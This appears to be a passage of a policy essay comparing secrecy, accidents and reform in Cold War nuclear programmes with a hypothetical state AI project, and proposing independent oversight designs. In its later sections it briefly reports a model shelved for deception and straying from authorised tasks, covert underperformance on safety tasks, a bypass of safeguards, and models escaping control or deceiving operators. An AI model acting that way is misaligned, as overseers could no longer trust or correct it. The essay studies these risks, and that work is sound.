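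Secrecy also kept plants from learning from each other. Mayak had three accidental chain reactions before an American processing plant had its first, in June 1958. McLaughlin and colleagues report that American and Russian specialists began discussing joint work on the subject only in the early 1990s. A warning about wide vessels would have revealed nothing about bomb design. But knowing about past accidents was not enough to prevent new ones, since Mayak had four more after its first three.

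Senior officials could be uninformed too. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a chapter written for officials who classify documents, warns that need-to-know rules can lead to bad decisions by keeping facts from the people in charge. Its example is the British navy, which chose an inferior gun-control system in 1912 and 1913 largely because it made the choice in secret. At Savannah River, however, habit rather than a need-to-know rule seems to have kept incident reports from the head of the AEC.

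Secrecy cost people living near the plants the chance to protect themselves. During the war Du Pont proposed a practice evacuation at Hanford, but General Groves refused because he thought it would destroy the project's security. The AEC was still withholding warnings in peacetime. A Senate staff study, reported by The Washington Post in 1989, found that some of Hanford's largest emissions from 1952 to 1954 had reached Spokane, 115 miles away. The study cited an AEC judgement that "nothing was to be gained by informing the public about the releases." The success of the Windscale milk ban suggests that warnings could have helped people avoid exposure, at least to iodine.

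Doctors also need warnings. In August 2019 a hospital in Arkhangelsk, Russia, treated people injured in an explosion at a military test site, but nobody told the staff that the patients might be radioactive. A specialist told The Moscow Times (2019) that washing the patients thoroughly would have prevented a doctor's exposure to caesium 137. The staff could have taken that precaution without knowing what had exploded.

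### Secrecy as protection against lawsuits

In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, a former deputy medical director of the Manhattan Project, recommended declassifying a report on two people whom doctors had injected with plutonium. He thought the rules no longer protected anything in it. After the AEC took over the project, one of its declassification officers blocked the release in February 1947. According to ACHRE, the officer feared "a devastating lawsuit" and a bad public reaction.

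On 17 April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood of the AEC made this a general policy. He wrote in a memorandum that the AEC should classify as secret any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits." When ACHRE released the memorandum, Deseret News (1994) noted that officials had said for decades that such secrecy served only national security.

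Haywood was writing about experiments, but ACHRE found that reviewers at first also applied the policy to routine checks on plant workers and accidental exposures to plutonium. Another colonel then said that only deliberate experiments needed to be secret. That September the AEC's acting medical adviser proposed restricting medical reports on criticality accidents and all documents with information on known public health hazards.

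Until at least April 1949, the AEC's insurance staff also reviewed medical reports before release. They warned that one report "might arouse some claim consciousness on the part of former employees," although they could not say that publishing it would harm the AEC.

In its 1995 final report, ACHRE concluded that AEC officials had publicly called for limiting secrecy to national security while privately using it to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. A 1951 presidential order restricted classification to national security, but officials continued to withhold information informally, telling researchers that some unclassified findings should still be kept from the press and public.

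Some officials may have believed secrecy was justified because hostile public opinion would endanger the weapons programme and therefore the country. ACHRE accepted that this argument could be legitimate for a vital programme, but thought it should meet a high standard. Nobody can tell how often it was the real reason for secrecy, partly because DOE could find only fragments of the records of the AEC's insurance and declassification branches.

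Fear of lawsuits outlasted the AEC. In 1987 a DOE official gave a conference of radiation protection specialists what he called "the party line." According to Brown (2023), in *Classified! The secret radiation files*, the profession feared lawsuits more than nuclear accidents.

According to AIP, a physics organisation, ACHRE urged the government to compensate people harmed in experiments. It also urged compensation for people whose participation the government had hidden from them to avoid liability or embarrassment, which would have made concealment itself a reason to pay.

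### What secrecy protected

Weapon designs were worth protecting. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed details of the American plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet device closely followed that design. But the government could tell the public a good deal without giving designs away. In August 1945 it published the Smyth Report, a book-length account of the Manhattan Project. Groves, Oppenheimer and others had first checked that it contained nothing useful to a bomb builder, according to OSTI, the Department of Energy's office for scientific information.

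Emissions were a harder case. A plant has to dissolve more fuel to extract more plutonium, so its radioactive gases could reveal its output. ACHRE found that a 1952 AEC report on detecting foreign plutonium plants relied on Hanford's own routine environmental surveys. The Defense Department had earlier objected to an AEC pamphlet on radioactive waste, arguing that describing Hanford's pollution controls could help the Soviet Union hide its plants. In October 1949 the AEC decided to publish the pamphlet, which gave no specific numbers.

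Iodine readings alone would have given a rival only a rough estimate of production. Iodine 131 decays quickly, so an error of eight days in the assumed cooling time would change the estimate by a factor of two. A rival who did not know whether Hanford's scrubbers were running could be wrong by a factor of ten. Once the AEC understood the danger from local milk, it could therefore have given advice about it while keeping cooling times and scrubber performance secret.

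The same reasoning applies to contaminated fish in the Columbia River. In 1954 Herbert Parker, Hanford's manager, warned that parts of the river might have to be closed to public fishing. Officials worried about the public reaction and worried that contamination figures would reveal plutonium output. For many years Hanford published neither figures nor a warning. A notice closing a stretch of river would have revealed much less about output than the figures, and a foreign agent could have sampled the river anyway.

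The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) distinguished three things that officials might keep secret: that a risk exists, why they are taking it, and the technology involved. People nearby usually need to know only that the risk exists and how to avoid it.

| Information withheld | Secret it might have revealed | Could officials have given a useful warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination of the Techa | Mayak's existence and output | Yes; they banned use of the water at Metlino without giving the reason |
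| Mayak explosion, 1957 | Mayak's existence | Yes, about food and land, though it would have confirmed an accident |
| Polonium from Windscale | Material used in bomb triggers | Only in general terms; the milk ban covered iodine |
| Plutonium from Rocky Flats, 1957 | That the plant handled plutonium | Only in general terms |
| Green Run, 1949 | Methods of detecting Soviet plants | Yes, but planners did not yet know about the danger from milk |
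| Savannah River incidents | Little in most cases | Yes; the public could buy one detailed report in 1973 |
| Propellant at Baikonur, 1960 | Missile design | Yes, by telling the doctors privately |
| American report on an oxygen fire | Test details | Yes, by circulating the fire findings alone |
| Radon in uranium mines | None | Yes |

American officials could give warnings more easily than Soviet officials, because the United States had acknowledged Hanford in 1945, while Mayak's existence was secret. A warning could also alert a rival to an accident. But in most of these cases, officials could have reduced the danger without revealing how a weapon worked or how much material a plant produced.

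Withholding warnings also harmed the agencies in the long term. *Responsible Openness*, a report by the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board (SEAB), found that decades of secrecy had made the public suspicious of DOE and undermined the department's ability to do its work.

### What changed after the accidents

| Case | Time until the public knew | Independent inquiry? | Technical fix | Change in authority | Did it last? |
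|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Techa, 1949 to 1951 | About 40 years | No | Waste sent to Lake Karachay; new wells | None | The plant used the lake for decades |
| Mayak tank, 1957 | 32 years | No | Food limits; safer farming | None | Farming changes did |
| Windscale, 1957 | Days; about 30 years for the full findings | No | Both reactors closed | Civilian inspectorate in 1959; main Windscale plants licensed in 1971 | Yes |
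| Rocky Flats, 1957 | Days; about 13 years for the plutonium outside the plant | No | Better filters | None | Filters did, but flammable material increased |
| Baikonur, 1960 | 29 years | No | Inquiry recommended new tests and launch procedures | None known | Unclear |
| Thresher, 1963 | At once; over 50 years for most testimony | Partly: Navy inquiry, then Congress | SUBSAFE certification | Internal safety office by the mid-1980s | Yes, with a lapse |
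| Apollo 1, 1967 | At once; findings within three months | Partly: NASA's board, then Congress | New hatch; fewer flammable materials | Advisory panel in 1967 | Panel did, but NASA's caution faded |
| Soyuz 1, 1967 | At once; decades for most details | No | New parachute container | None | Yes |
| Rocky Flats, 1969 | Soon after the fire | Partly: AEC inquiry, then Congress and outside scientists | Nitrogen, sprinklers and fire walls | None directly | Fixes did, until production ended |
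| Savannah River incidents, 1957 to 1988 | Up to about 30 years | Yes, by the late 1980s | Lower power; repairs | Advisory board in 1988 | Board lost its quorum in 2025 |

Almost every case led to some technical improvement, but only four led to a clear change in authority. The technical improvement usually came first. The Navy created SUBSAFE within two months of losing the Thresher but added the safety office about two decades later. Windscale's reactors never restarted, but the site's main plants were not licensed for another 14 years. A producer can install a filter without giving up any control, and the filter may also prevent an expensive shutdown, whereas an independent regulator could stop production.

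The Apollo 1 fire is the main exception, because Congress created NASA's safety panel before astronauts flew in the redesigned spacecraft. But the panel could only advise, which made it easier for NASA to accept.

Reform and cover-up often went together. Macmillan hid the full Windscale report while his government prepared a law to regulate power stations. Soviet officials protected villagers' food without telling them about the explosion, and Soyuz engineers fixed the parachute while details of the crash stayed secret. An agency that fixed a fault was therefore not necessarily honest about the accident.

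Hanford's large cut in iodine releases after the war shows that reform could work in secret, but also that officials could easily suspend it. In 1948, without pressure from an informed public, the AEC set up a group to study air pollution from its plants. The group's chairman thought "no limit short of zero should be considered satisfactory for the present." But in December 1949 the Green Run bypassed the controls, and outsiders could not object because they knew about neither the emissions nor the controls.

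### Why some accidents led to reform

Visible harm led to faster action. The AEC's handling of beryllium and uranium is an unusually good comparison because the agency was the main buyer of both, its New York office wanted to control both hazards, and its legal power over private producers was uncertain in both cases.

Beryllium, a metal used in bombs, made people ill soon after exposure. Some died, including five who lived near a plant in Lorain, Ohio. In June 1948, after newspapers covered the cases, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) set a provisional exposure limit. Its New York office enforced the limit even though the AEC's medical division wanted to leave the matter to the states.

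Uranium miners' lung cancers took at least ten years to appear. Atomic Energy Commission headquarters rejected a proposal from its New York office to put health requirements in mining contracts, then transferred uranium buying to Washington. Enforceable federal standards for the mines took nearly two decades. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments considered the essential difference to be the delay before illness and the resulting lack of publicity.

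That explanation is probably right, but there were other reasons. The AEC badly wanted domestic uranium, and hundreds of scattered mines were harder to police than a few factories. Visible harm was also not enough to bring reform in a country without a free press. After the Mayak explosion, the local press explained away the strange colours in the sky.

All four changes in authority in the table happened in Britain or the United States, where legislators could demand answers and newspapers could print them. But legislators and newspapers could do little without documents. The Green Run stayed secret for 37 years despite a free American press. Activists first had to persuade DOE to release Hanford's records in 1986, according to ACHRE. Karen Dorn Steele, a journalist in Spokane, then broke the story, as the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Environmental Studies* recounts. In Britain, a free press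 and Parliament did not stop Macmillan from hiding the Windscale findings or exempting the Atomic Energy Authority from licensing.

Demand for weapons material explains why plants closed better than it explains why they were repaired. Rocky Flats resumed some work within months of the 1957 fire, when the weapons programme was expanding. The government suspended plutonium work there in 1989, and the end of the Cold War soon removed the main reason to restart it. But in 1969 the AEC still needed bomb cores, and it spent heavily on fire protection because a fire had just shown that poor protection could halt production. DOE did not always put supply first either; in 1988 it postponed restarting P-Reactor despite warnings of a tritium shortage.

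A foreign accident could prompt reform even when a country's own accidents had not. Savannah River had decades of incidents on record, but Chernobyl, which became public within days, prompted the reviews of the American production reactors. The Mayak explosion, which the Soviet and American governments both kept quiet, prompted no similar review of Hanford's waste tanks.

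## Which lessons carry over to a state AI project

Private companies build the most capable AI models known to the public. The American government does not own such a project, but in 2026 it began to intervene in the companies' work, sometimes in secret.

### How far governments direct AI

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a Manhattan Project-style programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. A few months later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026).

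The nearest official counterpart is the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy (DOE) has led since November 2025. It aims to double scientific productivity within a decade with AI (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). After a year, about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion. Companies had pledged another $2.5 billion, partly as computing power and access to their models (Wilkinson 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). But both chambers of Congress rejected a request for a $1.2 billion budget for DOE's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would limit Genesis work to about $468 million.

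The mission mainly applies AI to scientific problems, so it falls well short of what the commission proposed. If it grew into a state AI project, it would be run by the department that still judges its own safety at the weapons plants.

The government has intervened more forcefully through export law. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the method had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public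 models could also find. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, has worked less visibly. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three companies told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did, but a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused. The NSA is also considering whether to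 require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research and whether to require that it see significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. VandeHei writes that the administration has also "rejected or pulled back several models", and likens this to a secret regulatory regime.

The government's publicly stated policy leans towards self-regulation. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes a voluntary accord under which AI companies would in effect police themselves. Clayton's task force is meant to keep America in the lead.

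The American government already has a form of stop authority over private AI companies, although it has used that authority for national security reasons and with little explanation. Officials might not use it the same way against their own project. The AEC, for example, could have ordered Hanford to stop at any time, but it wanted the plutonium.

China's government also steers its AI companies. In 2017 its cabinet published the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba build the models, but since August 2023 companies have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public AI services that could sway opinion. The Soviet Union kept Mayak secret for decades, and these published policies would look much the same if China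 also had a secret state AI project. American officials who assume that such a project exists would feel race pressure even if they were wrong.

### The case against the nuclear analogy

Many specialists think the nuclear comparison misleads more than it helps. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, object mainly to proposals to control the spread of AI the way treaties control the spread of nuclear weapons. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, so inspectors can check for those two activities. AI has no comparable division between civilian and military use, because a system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Governments can often detect when another country moves reactors or centrifuges across a border, but not when someone copies an AI model's files.

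Klyman and Piliero also point out that in 2023 companies built 51 notable AI models and governments built two. They accept one important similarity between AI and nuclear technology, since both need scarce physical inputs. For AI these are advanced chips, and the United States and China together had more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power. They suggest agreements on conduct at sea and in space, and the risk assessments governments require for research on dangerous germs, as better precedents than nuclear treaties.

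The historian Adam Tooze objects in *Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026) that investors' money and debt drive today's AI race, and he repeats a colleague's remark that ending the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. He also suspects that people choose historical analogies because they know the story ended tolerably well. That suspicion has less force against a comparison built on accidents, but the economic objection matters a good deal. It means that AI companies are under a pressure to continue that General Electric, which worked at Hanford for no profit, never faced.

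Gibbons finds the analogy useful for one purpose. An American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can similarly decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But she thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy and that the government needs time to deal with the threats. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks.

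*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, contains the fullest defence of the analogy. Hatz agrees that nuclear technology and AI differ greatly but argues that comparing them can still supply concepts and warnings. In her view, finding that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. This is reasonable, but it makes the analogy hard to refute, since both similarities and differences count in its favour.

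Most of these objections concern treaties and the spread of weapons. They apply less to lessons about how organisations behave, because a secret government project would have managers, deadlines and contractors whatever it made. A fair test of each lesson is therefore whether the cause behind it in the nuclear and space programmes would also be present in an AI project.

### The lessons one by one

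The verdicts below assume that a government directs one or more companies in secret and believes a rival is close behind.

| Lesson from the nuclear and space programmes | Does it carry over? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards accepted in a hurry outlast the deadline | In part | Developers replace models quickly, but copies survive |
| Long success makes people careless | Holds | Uneventful use builds up fast |
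| Producers judge their own safety too leniently | Holds, with exceptions | The same conflict of interest |
| Insiders who object need someone independent to turn to | Holds | Clearances would give managers the same power |
| Technical fixes come more easily than changes in authority | In part | The hazard lies in the product itself |
| Numerical limits make safety enforceable | Fails for now | No agreed unit of dose |
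| Outsiders can eventually find traces of a hidden accident | Fails | No plume, and the project holds the logs |
| Visible harm brings reform | In part | Some harm would be obvious, some untraceable |
| Nearly all the experts work for the producer | Fails for now | Several private firms hold the expertise |
| Those who take the risk escape the harm | In part | A severe failure could reach them too |
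| Secrecy about hazards costs more than it protects | In part | A hazard can itself reveal a capability |

At Hanford and Mayak, equipment chosen in a hurry stayed in use for years or decades. AI developers replace their models within months, so staff have less time to get used to a bad design. But copies of a model can stay in use after its developer has replaced it. Klyman and Piliero note that once a developer releases a model openly, little can stop it from spreading, and that others can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it on dangerous data. A secret project would presumably not release its models, but a thief could release a stolen one. Officials could then shut down their own copy without removing the hazard.

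A run of success is enough to make people complacent, and an AI project can have one quickly. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, so a model can go through an enormous amount of uneventful use within weeks. That record is weaker evidence about the model's successor, which may be able to do things no earlier model could. Savannah River's operators made a similar mistake when they became so used to harmless errors that they ignored one they did not understand.

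### Can a producer stop itself?

The best recent evidence against a pessimistic reading comes from OpenAI. In September 2026 the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had shown more deception and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI did this with strong competitors close behind, so developers under race pressure do not always put speed ahead of safety.

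The companies' behaviour over cryptography supports the same conclusion. They told the government about findings it might not otherwise have learned of, and according to Reuters, three of them paused valuable research when asked. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as it uses a transparent process set out in law.

These examples weaken the lesson about self-regulation but don't overturn it. The nuclear plants had similar cases, such as the Du Pont scientists who insisted on cutting the power of Savannah River's reactors. OpenAI wrote the standard that its model failed, and it also ran the tests, so outsiders can't know how many models passed that should have failed. It stopped a release, which is a smaller step than stopping development.

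A state project would also have different incentives. A company that sells an unreliable model may lose customers and face lawsuits, while a secret project would have a single customer that wanted the product badly. But a project that did not depend on investors would escape the financial pressure that Tooze describes. If the government hired listed companies as contractors, the project might face pressure from both its customer and investors.

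If the NSA required clearances for cryptography research, officials could end a researcher's work in the field by withdrawing a clearance, as they could at the weapons plants. Reuters notes that the government has rarely used clearance requirements to restrict theoretical science. At present, an AI researcher who falls out with one company can often find work at another, which offers some of the protection that Gofman's professorship gave him. An industry-wide clearance rule would weaken that protection, and merging the companies into one project would remove most of it.

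### A hazard without a dose or a plume

The nuclear production accidents started in reactors, vessels, gloveboxes and waste tanks, which engineers could usually make safer without making the bomb worse. Longer cooling times, for example, would have reduced Hanford's iodine releases and yielded the same plutonium a little later. In AI, the main hazard is the product itself. A model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, so removing the danger may mean removing a capability the government wanted. Managers are likely to resist such a change much more than nuclear managers resisted new filters. Stopping work would also achieve less than at a nuclear plant, because a trained model remains dangerous if someone steals it.

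Safety rules are harder to write and enforce for AI than for radiation because AI has no agreed unit of dose. After the Windscale fire, officials could set a limit on the radioactive iodine in a litre of milk and test samples against it. AI researchers have many tests of what a model can do, but no common measure of how much harm it may cause. In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic thought that one narrow way around the safeguards was no reason to withdraw a model, while the government evidently thought the danger was serious enough to justify withdrawal. Neither had a measurement that could settle the question. Compensation would also be harder, since the American programme for weapons workers relies on dose to estimate whether radiation caused a cancer.

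Testing a model is also less conclusive than testing a pipe joint was, because a model may behave differently depending on how it interprets its task, as OpenAI found in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026).

AI also has no equivalent yet of the narrow vessels that stay safe even when an operator makes a mistake. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass, and it relies on several layers of defence and on monitoring. Limits on chips come closest to a physical barrier, because nobody can train an advanced model without chips. These limits restrict who can build a model but do little to control one that already exists.

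Radioactive material let outsiders check official statements. Martell and Poet found plutonium in the soil around Rocky Flats, and Medvedev found signs of the Mayak explosion in papers about fish. If a secret project's model escaped its controls or deceived its operators, the only evidence might be in the project's own computer logs. Outsiders would notice some failures, such as a large cyberattack, but might not be able to trace them to the project. Visible harm would therefore be less likely to lead to reform than it was after the Apollo 1 fire. Klyman and Piliero write that nuclear governance was a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and they hope that AI regulation will not need a comparable disaster.

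### Who has the expertise, and who gets hurt

No AI organisation has the near-monopoly on experts that Britain's Atomic Energy Authority had in 1957. Several companies know how to build advanced models, so a government could ask experts from outside its project to review it, though they might work for a competitor. The US government has less expertise of its own. VandeHei writes that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to probe the best models for dangerous weaknesses. If officials chose to concentrate the companies' best people in a single project, they would recreate Britain's shortage of independent reviewers.

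The worst harm from nuclear production fell on villagers, soldiers, miners and ordinary workers, and seldom on the people who ran the plants. A severe AI failure might be different, because a system beyond its makers' control could also harm officials and their families. Naval Reactors, whose crews live beside their reactors, offers some reason to think that sharing the risk would encourage caution.

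But shared danger protects people only if those making the decisions believe the danger is real. Marshal Nedelin stayed close to the leaking missile at Baikonur, apparently because he did not think it would explode. The Cold War lesson still holds for many lesser harms from AI, such as fraud or attacks on a hospital's computers, because these would also fall mainly on people with no part in the decision.

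### When knowing a rival's capability raises the risk

The historical accidents are a strong argument for openness about hazards, but a mathematical model of an AI race seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) describes teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c − s* wins. The winner's system is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

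Suppose two teams each have a capability that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, and each thinks that losing to its rival would be as bad as a disaster. Each team therefore cares only about its chance of winning safely.

If a team knows only its own capability, its best choice is to set safety at half that capability. When the rival does the same, the rival's score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the team's chance of winning is *c − s*. Its chance of winning safely is then

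*s × (c − s)*

which is highest when *s = c/2*. Teams with capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0 would choose safety levels of 0.6 and 0.5. The stronger team would win by 0.6 to 0.5, with a 40 percent chance of disaster.

Suppose each team knows both teams' capabilities. The weaker team gains nothing from being careful and losing, so it will drop its precautions if that lets it win. With no precautions, it scores 1.0. The stronger team can stay ahead only by cutting its safety to about 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 80 percent.

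| Capabilities | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if both teams know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1.0 | 40% | 80% |
| 1.6 and 0.4 | 20% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 33% | 42% |

Knowing each other's capabilities raises the risk when the teams are close and lowers it when one is far ahead, because a team with a large lead can afford to be careful. On average, it raises the risk in this example. If the teams did not know even their own capabilities, both would choose complete safety. The average effect of knowing each other's capabilities depends on the assumptions, however. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1, the average risk is 67 percent with or without this knowledge, and if losing matters less to the teams, the knowledge can reduce the risk.

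This is consistent with the historical evidence, because the model concerns information about how far ahead a rival is, while Mayak's operators, the uranium miners and Hanford's neighbours lacked information about a danger. In the model, every team already knows exactly how safe its system is, so no accident can result from ignorance and no team can learn from another's accident. A state project could therefore tell others what had gone wrong and how to prevent it while keeping its most advanced capabilities secret.

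The two kinds of information are harder to separate in AI than they were at Hanford. In the code-breaking research, for example, a newly discovered weakness in encryption is a hazard to everyone who relies on that encryption, and the discovery also shows how capable the finder's model is. The December 2026 warning separated the two fairly well. Users learned that some encryption was weaker than experts had thought and that newer standards were unaffected, which was enough for them to know they should upgrade. But according to VandeHei, the companies and the government had been discussing the matter privately since the summer, so users lost some months of preparation time.

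Keeping capabilities secret may also fail. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, expects the main ideas of even a heavily guarded AI project to leak. Rivals would then stay close, leaving little time for safety work at the end. Even if secrecy holds, a government that cannot see its rival's progress may assume the worst and act as if the race were close.

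Sharing safety methods may also have a drawback. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety can increase the risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. This is a reason to watch how a project uses better safety methods, but it only weakly supports withholding them. Criticality accidents declined after 1965 while plants were adopting better methods and continuing production.

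A state AI project can keep secrets from a rival without keeping them from its own safety reviewers. Reviewers need to see the project's capability results to judge its hazards, because a more capable model is often more dangerous.

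## Designing independent safety oversight for a government-run AI project

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) had access to secret work at American weapons plants, but that access gave it no control over them. A government that wanted independent oversight of a state AI project would have to grant access and also decide who appoints the overseers, what they can forbid, how soon they learn of problems and who can overrule them.

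Two reports deal directly with a government-run project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven features for an American project to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at every mental task. They are reporting rules, pause rules, a board with binding authority, auditors alongside a separate team that estimates risk, a unit that follows rivals' progress, research on how to verify treaties, and limits on letting AI do the project's own research. Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project* and worry most about Chinese espionage. They also want something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group can use the technology unchecked.

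Most other proposals are about private companies. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Congress should create a review agency, because the order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 followed no standard process. Three major bills were also before Congress, but none had become law by early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

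| Proposal | Who would check the work | Power to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Hastings-Woodhouse | A board of technical experts, plus auditors inside the project | The board must approve major steps; any technical employee can start a short pause |
| Rasser | A review agency created by law | New emergency powers, proportionate to the problem |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 version) | Private verifiers that the developer hires and the government licenses | The commerce secretary can suspend work for 45 days, or 90 after a formal finding |
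| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before releasing a model |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary can block a release or order an emergency stop |

These bills might not cover a state AI project. The July version of the FRONTIER Act excludes "lawful federal activity" from its definition of catastrophic risk (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, but Congress and Parliament similarly exempted government nuclear plants in the 1950s. A state project would therefore probably need its own law.

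### Where the overseer sits and who appoints it

A safety office inside the project would be quickest to set up and would know the work best. Naval Reactors shows that internal oversight can succeed, but its success there depended on a powerful director who cared about safety. The AEC's director of regulation also worked for the agency that ran production, and he could only advise on the weapons reactors.

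A regulator in another department, such as Commerce, would not be judged on the project's output. But the commerce secretary serves the same president as the project's director, and under the July version of the FRONTIER Act the secretary would also appoint the official in charge of AI security. If the president badly wanted to beat a rival, both departments would feel that pressure.

Hastings-Woodhouse prefers a separate civilian board of technical experts, chosen much as members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) are. The main weakness of this method is that presidents can leave seats empty, and presidents of both parties let the DNFSB lose its quorum. An empty seat on an advisory board gives the organization it oversees more freedom. If the AI project needed the board's approval to train a new model, an empty seat could delay the project, so the president would have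 a reason to fill it.

The president might fill a seat on the oversight board with someone compliant, or remove a member who objected. In June 2025, President Donald Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, before his term ended. Requiring the president to choose from an outside list, such as the one the National Academy of Sciences keeps for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, would limit whom he could appoint but would not stop him from dismissing members.

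Experts on AI risk are also harder to identify than experts on reactor safety. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in the study of catastrophic risk. She therefore wants members with specific knowledge of how people could lose control of AI or badly misuse it, and warns that a record of general AI research is not enough.

Nomination and confirmation can take many months. This delays the project only if officials start after the project does, so Congress would do best to create the board first. The SAFE AI Act has this timing problem, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the Act's biggest weakness.

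### Clearance, access and technical staff

Overseers cannot inspect secret work without security clearances. If the project's own security office granted those clearances, its managers could keep out a critic, so a different agency would have to grant them. The law would also have to state that overseers have a need to know, because a clearance alone does not guarantee access. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board had clearances in 2018 when the Department of Energy restricted what the board could see, and the board regained full access only because Congress intervened.

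Hastings-Woodhouse would give board members the same access to data centres, information and staff as contractors working on site. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would give private verifiers about as much access, including to unredacted records at any time. Clearance checks are slow, but officials could clear a reserve of reviewers in advance.

Access is of little use to overseers who cannot interpret what they see. DOE's local safety branch lacked the expertise to check Du Pont's explanation of the missed prediction at P-Reactor. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) likewise argues that a rule requiring approval for AI is only as strong as the staff and tools of the agency that enforces it, in this case the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It adds that with only about five leading developers, government assessors could be faster and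 more independent than a new industry of private ones. The case for government assessors is even stronger when there is only a single state project to assess.

Recruiting the assessors would be difficult if the project had already hired most of the specialists. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from CAISI and independent research groups such as METR, which tests advanced models. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026), the MONITOR Act's sponsor, also supports on-site reviewers, calling truly independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he has heard. However, reviewers who work beside the same engineers for years may come to share their assumptions, as DOE's local officials seem to have done at Savannah River. Rotating them would reduce this risk but sacrifice some experience.

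The reviewers would also need their own computers. Otherwise they would have to borrow machines from the project just when its staff wanted them for training. Setting aside 2 percent of the project's computing power would slow training by roughly 2 percent, but it could save time overall if reviewers explained odd results sooner.

### Power to advise, license or stop

An advisory board delays a project the least, because work can continue while the board writes its recommendations. But managers in a hurry can answer politely and change little. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board needed almost ten years to close its 2004 recommendation on the Department of Energy's oversight.

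Under licensing, the project may not proceed until the overseer agrees. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases a model. A secret project might never release one, so it would need approval at earlier points. Hastings-Woodhouse lists four: before the main training begins, after it ends, before the project's own staff use the model, and before the model gets access to more systems or data. At each point, the technical staff would present a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that the next step is safe. A supermajority of the board would have to accept it.

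Independent review could be slow. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary 30-day review of new models, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the project waited for four reviews of that length, each model would take 120 days longer. Reviewers on site could do much of the work while training continued, but some delay would remain.

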